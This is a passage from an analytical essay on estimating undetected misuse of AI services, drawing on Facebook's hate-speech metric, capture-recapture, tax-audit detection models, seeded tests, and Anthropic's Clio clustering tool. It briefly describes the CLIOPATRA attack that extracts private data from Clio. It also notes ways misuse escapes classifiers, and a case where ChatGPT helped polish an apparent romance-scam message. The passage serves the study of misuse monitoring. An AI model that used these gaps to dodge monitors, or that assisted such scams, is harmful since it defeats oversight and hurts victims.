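Rosen, Meta's vice president of integrity, replied to the Journal's reporting in 2021 with *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook*. He put the prevalence of hate speech at 0.05%, or five views in every 10,000, and the proactive rate at over 97%. He argued that counting removals ignored much of the company's work. Facebook removes a post automatically only when its software rates the post as very likely to be hate speech, to avoid deleting posts that condemn hate speech or describe experiences of it. It shows less certain cases to fewer people instead.

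This is a fair objection to using the 3–5% estimate to measure everything Facebook did about hate speech, but a prevalence of 0.05% does not contradict the estimate. Prevalence is hate speech's share of what people see, so a platform could have very little hate speech and still remove almost none of it. Rosen conceded that the proactive rate "doesn't tell us what we are missing."

Few other companies publish a comparable figure. *Operationalizing content moderation “accuracy” in the Digital Services Act* (2023) identified only three platforms that did so: Facebook, YouTube and Snap. It described Facebook's exact method as unclear.

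### Current criticism of the metric

In January 2025, Meta largely stopped removing hate speech automatically. The Online Hate Prevention Institute's *Is Meta underreporting hate speech?* notes that Facebook's removals fell by 79% while prevalence hardly changed, and argues that "this should not be possible." The institute concludes that either Facebook had been removing huge amounts of material that nobody would have seen, or the prevalence metric doesn't measure what people see.

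A change in Meta's rules is one of at least two other explanations. Meta rewrote them to permit some posts that target immigrants and LGBTQ people, according to Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes*. Posts that no longer break the rules aren't counted in either the removals or the prevalence figure, even if people see more of them.

The other explanation, based on the leaked estimate, is that the metric works properly but the earlier removals achieved very little. If the removed posts would have drawn 4% of all views of hate speech, leaving 79% of them up would raise prevalence from 0.05% to only about 0.052%, a change too small to show in a figure with two decimal places. This is only a possibility, because the estimate dates from 2021 and Meta's software has changed since. Outsiders would need the labeled samples to tell which explanation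 is right.

The institute also objects to the scale. It calculates that 100,000 Australian Facebook users see hateful material 577,430 times a year, or about six times each. This is a reasonable way to present the same information, and it sounds more serious than a few hundredths of a percent. But the institute's worldwide total of 5.8 billion views a year seems to be a mistake, since six views for each of three billion users would be about 18 billion.

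In June 2026, the Center for Countering Digital Hate reported that abuse of American lawmakers on Facebook had jumped after the policy changes. The Star's *Watchdog* (2026) quotes Meta's answer that "the prevalence of hateful conduct did not increase throughout 2025." Again, both statements could be true. Comments about politicians are a small part of what people see on Facebook, so abuse in them could double without visibly changing the overall rate. Some of the comments also called for violence, which Meta counts under a different policy from hateful conduct.

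Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), which covers the first half of 2026, describes prevalence as consistent in most areas and does not list hateful conduct as an exception. The largest change on Facebook was in violent and graphic content, which rose from about 0.15% to about 0.20% of views. Meta attributes the rise to real-world events.

Changing who labels the samples complicates such comparisons. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) announced in March that AI tools would help measure prevalence from the next reports onward. Changes in labeling have affected the results before. In late 2025, the measured prevalence of nudity and sexual activity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%, apparently because Meta had improved its reviewers' training and workflows. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2024* (2024) also attributed a rise in the figure for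 violent content on Facebook that year to better reviewer training.

AI labelers could also bring back the dependence that random sampling is supposed to remove. If a company uses similar models to enforce its rules and to label the sample, both may miss the same content. In the web-text study, Pangram's commercial detector missed 36% of the English test texts that Pangram's open model had missed, but only 4% of those the open model had caught. For this reason, Pinterest keeps its labeler separate from its enforcement models and uses the enforcement scores only to choose the sample.

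### Harms outside the labelers' instructions

A random sample of 1,000 conversations from the imaginary week would include about ten cases of pressure over wills and about ten of phishing. But labelers working from the lab's taxonomy would label the wills cases harmless, as happened in OpenAI's early moderation data. A larger sample would not change this. The Online Hate Prevention Institute makes the same complaint about Facebook's metric, which counts only the hate speech that Meta recognizes.

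Redefining a category changes the count even if the content stays the same. In 2020, Facebook stopped classifying "cruel and insensitive" content as hate speech, so it revised its published figures on removals and proactive detection for three quarters.

Unlike a file of flagged cases, a stored sample contains the text of the will conversations. If the lab later added a category for them, it could relabel the sample and estimate how common they had been all along. Pinterest relabels past samples when its policies change. Its experts also study widely viewed violations that recur from day to day, and some of these turn out to be new threats. But an item reaches those experts only after the labeler has marked it as a violation, which would not happen to a conversation about a will.

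## Estimating missed cases by comparing detectors

Random sampling can be too expensive for a rare harm, and the people or models that label the sample also miss cases. A lab can instead estimate its missed cases by comparing detectors. Capture–recapture uses the overlap between two lists of cases. Detection-controlled estimation compares examiners who review similar material, and a seeded test measures how many planted cases a detector catches. Tax officials, software engineers and researchers who study human trafficking all use such methods. No AI lab appears to have published an estimate of its missed misuse based on any of them.

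### The overlap between two lists

Capture–recapture comes from wildlife research. A biologist catches some fish, marks them and puts them back, then catches more and counts the marked ones. If a fifth of the second catch has marks, the first catch was probably about a fifth of the fish in the lake.

A lab can do the same with two channels through which cases reach it. Suppose its detector finds 200 cases of a scam in a year and outside reports bring in 150, of which 30 are also on the detector's list. The detector therefore found 20% of the reported cases. If it found 20% of all the others too, there were 1,000 cases:

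estimated total = 200 × 150 / 30 = 1,000.

The two lists contain 320 different cases, so if the estimated total is 1,000, 680 are on neither list. Chance can shift this estimate considerably because only 30 cases are on both lists. Chapman's version of the formula, which corrects for small counts, gives a total of 978, with a 95% interval from about 700 to 1,260.

The calculation assumes that the channels are independent, meaning that a case on one list is no more likely than any other case to be on the second. Two classifiers built from the same harm taxonomy would break this assumption, because both would detect typical cases and miss odd ones. If the lists shared 60 cases, the estimate would fall to 500. The lab would conclude that 210 cases were missing from its lists, when the real number was 710.

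The lab should also expect an overlap of 60 if 500 of the 1,000 cases can't be caught by either channel. Among the 500 catchable cases, one channel finds 40% and the other independently finds 30%, so the expected overlap is 12%, or 60 cases. The formula then correctly estimates that there are 500 catchable cases but leaves out the rest. Running the same two channels for another year would make the estimate more precise but would still exclude the other 500 cases.

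Dependence can also push the estimate up. If the lab bans a scammer on the first day, there may be no victims to report the scam, so cases the detector catches are less likely to appear in the outside reports. An overlap of 15 would give an estimate of 2,000. Nobody can tell from the two lists alone which kind of dependence is present.

The lab also has to recognize when two records describe the same case. A victim may know a scammer's phone number but not which chatbot account wrote the messages. If the lab failed to match ten of the 30 shared cases, its estimate would rise from 1,000 to 1,500. False flags also raise the estimate. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026), a study of a computer-checked proof, works out the simplest case, where one list is complete and the other contains some errors. If 80% of the second list is correct, the estimate is 25% too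 high. A lab should therefore compare confirmed cases rather than raw flags.

A lab also has to decide whether to count conversations, accounts or the people behind them, since one scammer may have ten accounts. Weaver and Collins (2007) faced a similar choice in *Fishing for phishes*, which applied capture–recapture to two collections of reported phishing sites. Phishers hide on machines they have taken over and alter their web addresses to get past filters, and a collection may favor certain kinds of phishing. Weaver and Collins therefore grouped sites that behaved alike into scams and estimated the population in blocks of internet addresses.

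### Results from software and hidden crime

Software engineers treat each inspector's review of a document as one capture and use the overlap in the defects they find to estimate how many remain. Eick and colleagues applied the method to 13 reviews of planned features but could not check their estimates because the true number of defects was unknown. *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness* (2014) gives four inspectors as the minimum for useful estimates.

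With several captures, the cases that turn up only once help estimate how many were missed. *Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) gives an example in which six batches of reports from volunteer testers contained 12 different bugs, seven of which appeared in just one batch. The estimator predicted 24 bugs in total, which would leave 12 still to be found.

Britain used the method to estimate how many people were victims of trafficking in 2013. The data came from six sources: local authorities, charities and similar groups, police forces, other government bodies, the public and the National Crime Agency. Together they had recorded 2,744 potential victims, only 252 of whom were on more than one list. The government published an estimate of 10,000 to 13,000 victims as part of the strategy behind the Modern Slavery Act 2015.

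With more than two lists, a statistician can model some of the dependence between them, for example by letting the police and the charities share more cases than chance would produce. But someone has to choose which pairs of lists to treat this way. Silverman (2019) re-examined the estimate, which was his own, in *Multiple Systems Analysis for the quantification of Modern Slavery*. The central figure ranged from 10,700 to 14,200 as he merged or dropped lists and changed the rule for adding dependence. A small proportion of the possible models gave rather different answers, and some standard methods for choosing a model can select one of these.

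The reliability of the British estimate is disputed, and there is no true count of victims to check it against. *On the Reliability of Multiple Systems Estimation* (2021) cites a 2019 critique in which Whitehead and colleagues called the estimate unreliable, a reply saying they had misunderstood the method, and their response to that reply.

In a recent experiment with AI agents, the true count was known. Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, replayed recorded agent sessions while stopping and restarting the components that collect the logs, so that some log entries were lost. A separate ledger counted every action. Theodoro estimated the total by comparing the surviving logs with the final state of the system the agents had worked on, such as which records they had changed. The 95% interval contained the true number of actions in 269 of 277 runs. Theodoro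 excluded another 23 runs because of problems with their integrity. If they all count as failures, the success rate falls from 97% to just under 90%.

Without the final state, the interval contained the true number in only 10 of the 277 runs. The experiment interrupted both kinds of log at the same time, so they tended to lose the same actions. Two classifiers with the same definitions would similarly tend to miss the same cases. A victim's complaint is more like the final state, because it records a consequence and doesn't depend on how the lab's software classifies a conversation.

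The experiment also shows that a bad estimate can look like a good one. In one simulation, Theodoro made the logs lose 20% more of the actions that left no trace in the final state. The interval then contained the true number only 19% of the time, although it was barely wider than before. In another, matching records by what the action did instead of by an exact identifier cut how often the interval contained the true number from about 95% to 40%. A lab would have to examine how its channels work to judge whether they are independent, because it can't tell from the estimate.

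Estimates should also be separate for each harm. *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026), a software vendor's comparison of AI models with its own security scanner, found that Claude Opus 4.6 caught every SQL injection flaw on the scanner's list but none of the cross-site request forgery flaws. A combined estimate would be inaccurate for both types. The scanner scored 100% on everything because its own findings defined the list, a problem similar to verification bias.

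To use capture–recapture, a lab would need lists of confirmed cases from at least two channels that work differently. The lists would have to cover the same harm and period, and the lab would need a way to match cases between them. Labs probably have much of this already. But the method is likely to work best for scams and cyberattacks, because their victims complain. The lab in the earlier example could not use it for pressure over wills, because it has no list of those cases.

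### Differences between examiners

Capture–recapture requires that both channels had a chance to detect the same cases. Often only one person reviews each case, as in a tax audit. *Detection Controlled Estimation* (Feinstein, 1990) presents a method for this situation, and *An Econometric Analysis of Income Tax Evasion and Its Detection* (Feinstein, 1991) applies it to American audits.

The model has two equations. One describes the violation:

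evasion = *a* + *e*₁, or zero if that sum is negative.

Here *a* depends on the taxpayer, for example on income and on whether the person runs a business, and *e*₁ is random variation. The other equation describes detection:

share detected = *b* + *e*₂, limited to the range from 0 to 1.

In this equation, *b* depends on the examiner's identity and seniority and on how complex the return is. The audit record contains only the product of evasion and the share detected. When an examiner finds nothing, the return may be honest or the examiner may have missed all the evasion, so the model adds the probabilities of these two cases.

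Differences between examiners help separate the equations for evasion and detection. If two examiners audit similar taxpayers and one finds twice as much evasion, the other must be missing at least half. Feinstein had 2,267 audited returns for 1982 and 3,050 for 1985. In each year, 43 examiners had handled at least 15 of them. Some found evasion on a quarter of their returns and others on more than 90%. Using the model, Feinstein estimated that examiners detected about half of all evasion. The estimated total was 1.94 times the detected amount in 1982 and 1.96 times in 1985, with intervals from roughly 1.6 to 2.4.

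Human reviewers at a lab could play the examiners' role. Suppose three reviewers each read 10,000 conversations, assigned at random from the same queue, and confirm 90, 60 and 30 cases. Apart from chance variation, each batch contains the same number of real cases. That number still depends on how many cases the best reviewer missed.

| Share of cases the best reviewer finds | Real cases in the three batches | Cases missed | Total divided by cases found |
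|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 270 | 90 | 1.5 |
| 90% | 300 | 120 | 1.7 |
| 75% | 360 | 180 | 2.0 |
| 50% | 540 | 360 | 3.0 |

The comparison shows that the weakest reviewer finds a third as many cases as the best one, but it doesn't show which row is correct. Feinstein warned of this problem. In one version of the model, the data can be used to estimate only the product of the evasion rate and the detection rate, so frequent evasion with poor detection looks the same as rare evasion with good detection. Other versions can separate the two rates, but only by assuming a particular form for the equations. One result is a reason for caution about the absolute figures. Overstated deductions leave a paper trail and should be easier to catch than hidden income, but the model estimated that examiners caught a slightly smaller share of them.

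### The tax authority's multiplier

In a 1976 study, the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) estimated what its auditors missed by having them examine tax returns without the documents in which employers, banks and others report what they have paid people. It then compared the audit results with those documents. For every $1.00 the auditors had found of the income shown in those documents, they had missed another $2.28, according to the IRS's *Estimation of the Underreporting Tax Gap for Tax Years 2014–2016*. The IRS therefore began multiplying the income that auditors detected without such documents by a factor, typically 3.28.

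Feinstein estimated the total tax gap for 1987 at $83.7 billion, while the agency's own method gave $84.9 billion. The agreement is some evidence for both estimates, since the methods rest on different principles. But it doesn't rule out evasion that neither method could detect.

Different kinds of income also need different multipliers. When the IRS first used detection-controlled estimation, for the 2001 tax year, it estimated four. The lowest was 2.009, for easily visible income such as wages and interest on simpler returns, and the highest was 4.158, for less visible income such as rents on the same kind of return. Auditors were therefore finding about half of the missing income in the first category and about a quarter in the second. If a lab multiplied all its misuse counts by the same number, the ranking of harms would stay the same, and any errors in that ranking would remain.

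Some categories have too little data to estimate a multiplier. Tips are concentrated in a few occupations, so the IRS could not estimate undetected tips from its audits. It assumed that people underreport tips at the rate auditors had detected among the self-employed. That comparison is reasonable because both groups are often paid in cash, but a lab would have trouble finding a similar stand-in for a harm it knows little about.

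*Tax Evasion at the Top of the Income Distribution* (Guyton, Langetieg and colleagues, 2025) reports that random audits from 2006 to 2013 detected underreporting equal to 3.8% of true income, and that detection-controlled estimation added another 6.9%. Nearly two thirds of the total therefore depends on the model's assumptions that taxpayers are assigned to auditors more or less at random and that some auditors detect all underreporting.

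The second assumption fails badly for offshore accounts. Hardly any auditors found them, so comparing good auditors with bad ones couldn't show how many were missed. Guyton and colleagues could study this evasion because special enforcement campaigns had led taxpayers to disclose hidden accounts. Under their main assumptions, adding offshore evasion and evasion through private businesses raised the estimated share of income that the top 1% failed to report from 12.4% to 17.1%. They say the older method estimates evasion that is "detectable but undetected". If a lab's reviewers all work from instructions that don't mention pressure over wills, such cases would fall outside that description.

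### What the method would need at a lab

A lab would need to record who reviewed each conversation and what they decided, including when they found nothing wrong. It would also have to assign conversations to reviewers at random. Many review queues put urgent cases first, and a manager may send the hardest ones to specialists, who would then look worse than they are. Feinstein's model also assumes that examiners never report evasion that did not happen. That may be close to true of tax audits, but a lab would have to remove wrong flags before using the model.

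The rarity of some harms is a bigger obstacle. In 1982, auditors found understated income on 66% of returns, after weighting, so 15 returns would typically include about ten such cases. A reviewer reading random conversations might need most of a working year to find ten cases of a rare harm. Reviewers who read only flagged conversations would see many more cases, but the estimate would then cover only the cases reviewers miss, not those the detector misses.

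A lab could also compare versions of a detector instead of examiners. It could send each conversation to a randomly chosen version and compare how many confirmed cases each version produces. This would suit detectors that are too expensive to run on every conversation. If the lab can run all the versions on the same conversations, it can record which cases more than one version flags and use capture–recapture, although the versions would hardly be independent.

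### Planting known cases

In a seeded test, a lab plants cases of misuse in its own traffic and counts how many its systems catch. Dividing the number of real cases found by that share gives an estimate of the total. In the imaginary week with 100 phishing conversations, the detector produced 100 flags, of which 60 were correct. Suppose testers plant 200 phishing conversations in the traffic it examines, and it flags 150 of them, or 75%. Then

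estimated cases = flags on real users × precision / sensitivity = 100 × 0.6 / 0.75 = 80.

*How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate across Languages?* (2025) uses the same calculation to estimate how much false material language models produce in each language, with error rates specific to that language.

The estimate of 80 is right for the conversations that the detector examined, but it omits the 20 cases in the channel where the detector did not run. If the testers had spread their 200 planted conversations across all traffic, the detector would have caught about 120 of them, or 60%, and the estimate would have been 60 divided by 0.6, which is 100. Planted cases can therefore measure the whole process, including human review, as long as they enter it everywhere that real cases do and the reviewers don't know which cases are planted. Even then, 200 planted cases give a range of about 90 to 113 for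 the total, and that range doesn't account for chance in how many real cases the detector caught.

The larger problem is that planted cases resemble what testers already imagine. A tester writing phishing conversations starts from the lab's definition of phishing, as the detector's developers did. The tester's examples will tend to be clear, complete and in a language the tester speaks. A real offender may spread the work over several weeks, leave out the purpose or use another company's model for the incriminating part. If a detector caught 90% of planted cases but only 30% of real ones, a lab that detected 60 real cases would estimate a total of 67 when there were actually 200.

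Real past cases would make better seeds because no tester had to imagine them. But someone had already noticed them, so a lab that replayed old phishing conversations would learn little about phishing it had never detected.

Outside reports can serve as known cases, like those planted in a test, but the lab does not choose them. In the capture–recapture example, the detector caught 30 of the 150 reported cases, or 20%, and dividing its 200 cases by 20% gives the same estimate of 1,000 as before. The 1976 tax study used payment documents as its known cases in the same way. Testers plant cases they can imagine, while victims report what they notice and think worth reporting.

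Feinstein suggested giving outstanding examiners a set of reference cases to establish the true level of evasion. A lab could similarly plant cases in its best reviewers' queues and measure the share they catch. This would supply the measured detection rate that detection-controlled estimation lacks, and help the lab choose between the rows of the table above. The rate would apply only to cases like the planted ones.

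Seeded tests need the least new data of the three methods. They require a set of realistic cases, access to the live system and a count of confirmed real cases from the same traffic. Labs already publish part of this, such as the success rate of Anthropic's nuclear weapons classifier on invented prompts. But a success rate alone isn't enough to estimate how many real attempts there were.

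## Searching for harms that have no category yet

The methods described so far all start from a defined harm. A lab has to know what phishing is before it can plant phishing cases or ask reviewers to count them, and it has no such definition of pressure over wills. A lab can instead group conversations by what people are asking for, whether or not any rule forbids it, and look through the groups for anything unexpected. Anthropic built a tool for this in 2024 called Clio. It renamed the tool Anthropic Insights in August 2026, according to an update to Anthropic's *Clio* (2024).

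### From conversations to clusters

Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe a process with four main steps:

1. A small Claude model summarizes what the user asked for in each conversation, in at most two sentences and without names or other identifying details.
2. Software converts each summary into a list of 768 numbers, so that summaries with similar meanings get similar numbers. A standard algorithm then divides the summaries into clusters. The analyst chooses how many.
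3. A larger Claude model reads 50 summaries from each cluster and 50 from just outside it, and writes a short title and description. It also sorts the clusters into broader groups.
4. Analysts browse the clusters on a map, which they can color by language, growth or how often safety classifiers flagged the conversations. In safety investigations, a few authorized staff can open the conversations behind a suspicious cluster.

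The researchers estimate that Clio can process 100,000 conversations for about $49, far less than it would cost to pay someone to read them. They tested it on 19,476 generated conversations covering 20 known topics, and it assigned them to the right topic with 94% accuracy. Its accuracy was 84% on a second set, which covered 18 harmful topics.

Clio groups conversations by topic, and most people who ask about wills mean no harm. If the 100 conversations about pressuring a relative over a will occurred in the same week as 300 harmless ones about inheritance, they could be spread over several clusters and be a minority in each. The labeling model has instructions to choose a title that fits most of the summaries, so it might write "Draft letters to relatives about inheritance". If all 100 were in a cluster of their own, its title might catch an analyst's attention even though no rule mentions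 the subject. The summaries could hide the problem too, because a user who is pressuring his mother may say he is helping her put her affairs in order.

Tamkin and colleagues found that conversations form a continuum instead of separate groups, so the boundaries between clusters are partly arbitrary and depend on how many clusters the analyst chooses. Anthropic keeps that number secret because people could use it to work out how much coordinated activity would escape notice.

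### What Anthropic found with Clio

Clio's clearest successes involved accounts that looked harmless individually. In one cluster, many accounts had asked Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke a rule, but when staff investigated the accounts, they found a coordinated spam network and removed it. Another cluster contained sexually explicit role-play from many accounts that used the same complicated prompt. Anthropic does not usually ban an account for one explicit conversation, but it banned these because they were coordinated. Staff also used Clio to find accounts reselling access to Claude.

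Anthropic used Clio to look for unexpected harms when it released a model that could operate a computer, and again before the 2024 US elections. For the elections, Claude first selected conversations related to American politics or voting, and Clio then grouped them, so the search was open-ended only within a subject Anthropic had already chosen. Most of the election activity that staff removed was ordinary campaigning, such as writing campaign material, which Anthropic's policy already prohibited.

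The policy already covered the spam network, the explicit role-play and the reselling as well. Tamkin and colleagues report that the computer-use search helped staff understand the harms better, but they don't name a new one. So there is good published evidence that Clio can find unfamiliar patterns of prohibited conduct, but little evidence that it has found a harm with no category.

### Comparing clusters with classifier flags

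Clio can also show where existing detectors are weak. Tamkin and colleagues randomly sampled 500,000 conversations from two weeks in late 2024 and had Claude rate how concerning each one was, from 1 to 5. They then compared each cluster's average score with the share of its conversations that Anthropic's safety classifiers had flagged. The correlation was 0.71, so one measure accounts for about half of the variation in the other.

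Clusters with high concern scores but few flags may have contained misuse that the classifiers missed. The classifiers often failed to flag translations of sexually explicit text, although the policy prohibited them. They flagged 60% of the conversations in a cluster about writing uncensored novels with extreme sexual and violent content, and 31% in a cluster of "unconstrained" role-play on sensitive themes. Clusters with low concern scores but many flags suggested false alarms. These clusters included job seekers' résumés, security-related programming questions, and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons creatures.

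Some conversations in each cluster may have been within the rules, so the 60% and 31% are not estimates of sensitivity. A missing flag also doesn't mean that the user got what they wanted, since Claude may have refused.

A larger problem is that the comparison treats Claude's concern score as the ground truth. The researchers checked the score against human ratings of 200 conversations and found a rank correlation of 0.84. But Anthropic's automated tools had already flagged half of those conversations. The other half were chosen at random, so most were probably harmless. The check therefore gives little evidence of how well the score identifies harmful conversations that the classifiers miss, which are the ones it is supposed to find.

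The instructions for the score are also based on some idea of harm. Their examples of serious concern are self-harm, threats of violence and illegal activity. Claude might give a polite letter about a will a score of 1, and the classifiers would not flag it either, so the cluster would raise the correlation between the two measures.

Averages can hide a small share of harmful conversations even if the scores are right. If 5% of a cluster's conversations scored 5 and the rest scored 1, the average would be only 1.2. The published chart leaves out clusters below 1.75 to keep it readable, so this cluster would not appear until about 19% scored 5. Ranking clusters by their number of high scores would make these conversations easier to find.

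### What clustering can miss

Clio identifies patterns across many conversations, so it would miss a single case of extreme misuse. Larger samples help with harms that are only moderately rare. If a harm occurs in one conversation in 10,000, a sample of 500,000 should contain about 50 cases. Tamkin and colleagues assume clusters of 100 conversations in their cost estimate, so the 50 cases could make up half of a cluster. But the analyst would have 5,000 clusters to look through.

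Clio also can't determine what a user intends, especially if the user lies about the purpose or divides the work among several companies' models. The published results cover only people using Claude's free and Pro plans. Safety investigations add some API traffic but exclude organizations with zero data retention agreements. For reasons like these, the researchers warn that Clio cannot prove that a kind of misuse is absent. They treat its clusters as leads to investigate, and at launch, Anthropic did not allow automated bans based on them.

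### Other questions and other signals

The results also depend on what the analyst asks about each conversation. In spring 2026, Anthropic let research groups from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, use their own questions to analyze about 250,000 conversations per study. None of the groups was studying misuse, but some of the resulting categories revealed policy violations, and Anthropic shares such findings with its Safeguards team. The Stanford group asked what kinds of work people bring to Claude and found that more than half of conversations involved tasks that affect other people or are hard to undo. Asking about effects on other people might separate the pressure cases from harmless questions about wills better than asking about topic would.

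However, the question is difficult to word. Poor wording can produce misleading categories, and nobody in these studies could read the underlying conversations to catch the mistake. Anthropic's staff revise their questions over several weeks. The outside groups tested theirs on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, but some questions that worked there failed on Claude's traffic, which includes less casual and creative use.

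OpenAI has tried using users' reactions to find harms. In *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026), reasoning models with no list of failures to look for searched for ChatGPT conversations in which the user's mood worsened, decided whether the chatbot had done something wrong, and grouped the problems. Conversations where mood worsened were about twice as likely to contain a violation of the Model Spec, OpenAI's rules for how its models should behave.

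Sheahan was looking for the model's mistakes, but the search also turned up possible misuse. In one conversation, ChatGPT polished a message asking someone for a gift card, a common pattern in romance scams. The system selected the conversation only because the pleas in the message made the user seem distressed, which Sheahan calls "a fortunate catch". It might have missed a scammer who didn't seem distressed. It might also miss someone who gets good help with pressuring a relative, because that user would have no reason to become upset and the relative is not in the conversation.

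Rowe and colleagues built their taxonomy from Reddit posts, so they did not need access to any lab's conversations. Their 12 categories and 47 subcategories include some harms that would be hard to recognize as misuse, such as grief when a company discontinues an AI companion. But their filter excluded posts that did not explicitly mention an AI tool, so a post by a relative who didn't know a chatbot was involved would not be in the data.

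The filter may also miss more than its reported sensitivity of 97% suggests. The researchers measured sensitivity on 50 posts the filter had kept and 50 it had rejected, and their results imply one mistake among the rejected posts. But the filter kept only 575,000 of the 5.7 million posts in the full data. If it was wrong about one in 50 of all the posts it rejected, its sensitivity would be about 80%, though a single mistake is too little evidence to settle the figure.

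### The privacy cost of looking more widely

To find harms it has not defined, a lab has to analyze many conversations that give no cause for suspicion. In ordinary research, Clio discards clusters with too few accounts or conversations, and a model removes clusters whose descriptions contain private information. In a test on 5,000 conversations, Tamkin and colleagues found private information in about 10% of the original conversations and 1.5% of the summaries, but in none of the cluster descriptions.

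These protections also hide small clusters, where a new form of misuse might first appear. Anthropic therefore turns the protections off for safety investigations and lets authorized staff link the results to accounts, so the searches most likely to reveal an unrecognized harm also expose users the most. Outside experts Anthropic consulted also raised the issue of government access to the data.

Clio's ordinary privacy protections may be weaker than they seemed. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) describes an attack on a local copy of Clio containing invented medical conversations. It assumes that the attacker can add conversations to the data and already knows the target's age, gender and one symptom. The attack recovered the target's medical history in up to 65% of cases, but it succeeded less often on larger datasets. Anthropic acknowledged the general risk and described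 further protections it was exploring. An Imperial College London audit of the 2026 research program had been unable to identify any users, but Annamalai and colleagues argue that it did not consider this kind of attacker.

Google's Urania (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, *Urania*, 2025) offers a stronger privacy guarantee because it uses differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any single record can change the chance of each possible result. In tests, evaluators preferred its summaries to those from a system without the guarantee. Google later used it to study requests to its image generator in *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026). But limiting each record's influence also prevents Urania from reliably revealing a pattern that only a few records contain, so it suits common uses better than rare misuse.

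Covering business customers also conflicts with many customers' wish for zero data retention. Anthropic expected customers to dislike its 30-day retention rule but called it "essential to detect and prevent sophisticated attacks", according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that in November Anthropic released a public beta of Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which is meant to detect misuse while preserving zero data retention.

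A monitoring system may protect privacy well and still be poor at finding new harms. Alerts from OpenAI's Private Safety Processing contain only a category and a severity, so a harm that has no category yet would presumably produce either no alert or a misleading one.

### Estimating how many types remain

A lab that finds a new type of misuse still does not know how many others remain. Ecologists face the same problem when they collect insects in a forest and want to know how many species they have missed. They estimate that number using the species that appear only once or twice in the sample.

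Suppose a lab sorts 500 confirmed cases of misuse into 40 types, of which 12 appear once and six appear twice. The Good–Turing estimator gives the chance that the next case belongs to a new type:

12 / 500 = 2.4%.

This follows from treating a randomly chosen case from the 500 as the last to arrive. It would have been a new type only if no other case shared its type, which is true of 12 cases. With counts this small, the 95% interval runs from about 0.5% to 4.3%.

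A second estimator, Chao1, gives a minimum for the total number of types:

40 + 12² / (2 × 6) = 52.

The formula comes from comparing how many types should appear zero, one and two times. Let λ be the number of times a given type should appear in a sample of this size, and let *f*₀, *f*₁ and *f*₂ be the expected numbers of types seen zero, one and two times. If appearances follow a Poisson distribution, then, summing over all types,

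*f*₀ = Σ e^(−λ), *f*₁ = Σ λe^(−λ), *f*₂ = ½ Σ λ²e^(−λ).

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality implies that *f*₁² is at most 2*f*₀*f*₂, so the number of unseen types is at least *f*₁²/(2*f*₂). The number equals this bound if every type is equally common. If some types are much rarer than others, more than 12 could be unseen.

A version corrected for small counts gives 40 + (12 × 11)/(2 × 7), or about 49. Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026) use this version in *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* to estimate how many useful pieces of a prompt their search has not yet found.

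A lab can also use the two estimates to help decide whether to keep looking. If the 12 missing types together account for 2.4% of cases and are equally common, each accounts for 0.2%. The lab could then expect to find seven or eight of them in another 500 cases.

### Use in software testing

*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applied these methods to fuzzing, in which a program automatically generates inputs for other software to find flaws. An input corresponds to an insect, and the behavior it triggers, such as a path through the code, corresponds to a species. Böhme tested six programs for a combined 8.2 months with a fuzzer called AFL. The estimates had fairly little bias and improved with more inputs.

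This result is encouraging for labs because AFL bases new inputs on what it has already found instead of sampling at random, and a lab's investigators similarly follow up on past cases. But a fuzzer can keep generating inputs until the estimates stabilize, whereas a lab has only the cases it finds.

Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *An Upper Bound on the Probability*, estimate how likely a user is to encounter a defect that did not appear in testing. They use the same formula, the number of defects reported once divided by the number of reports. The result, which they call an upper bound, is one only on average. In a simulation with 20 equally common defects and 25 reports, the estimate averaged 29.3% and the true chance 27.7%, but the estimate was at least as high as the true chance in only 53% of samples. With 100 reports, this rose to 89%. The true chance in the example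 could therefore be higher than 2.4%.

The method also requires a count of the users who encountered each defect, which a list with one entry per defect lacks. A lab would have a similar problem if it combined a hundred conversations from separate scammers into one case file. Common types could then appear only once, and the estimate would be too high.

### What counts as a type

When applied to flagged cases, these estimators cover only the types of misuse that a lab's detectors can flag. Suppose 60 types exist, and the detectors cannot flag eight of them, including pressure over wills. Eventually the lab will see each of the other 52 types many times. Because no type will then appear only once, the Good–Turing estimate of the chance of a new type will be zero, and the Chao1 estimate of the total will be 52. The eight missing types could account for most of the misuse on the service without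 affecting either estimate. Böhme's estimates likewise cover only flaws that the testing tools can detect, and Spangher and colleagues limit theirs to what their own search could still find.

Sorting flagged cases into the lab's existing categories would make new types of harm even harder to find, because every case would go into a type the lab already recognizes. A lab would learn more by taking a random sample of all conversations and having reviewers describe any harm in their own words. The lab's estimates would then cover every type of harm the reviewers could recognize. The clusters produced by Clio, Anthropic's tool for grouping similar conversations, would not work as types of harm because the analyst chooses the number of clusters in advance.

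The estimates also depend on how finely reviewers divide the cases. They could treat phishing messages that pose as a bank and ones that pose as an employer as one type or two. The same 500 cases might produce any of these invented results:

| Division of cases | Types seen | Seen once | Seen twice | Chance that the next case is a new type | Chao1 estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | 15 | 1 | 2 | 0.2% | 15 |
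| Medium | 40 | 12 | 6 | 2.4% | 52 |
| Fine | 140 | 70 | 25 | 14% | 238 |

If reviewers treated every case as its own type, every new case would be a new type. So a lab can compare estimates between years only if its reviewers divide cases the same way each year. Reviewers could treat two cases as different types if a detector built for one would miss the other. Under that rule, pressuring someone over a will would be a separate type from investment fraud, even if the lab's policy put both under financial exploitation.

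## What reports from outside the lab add

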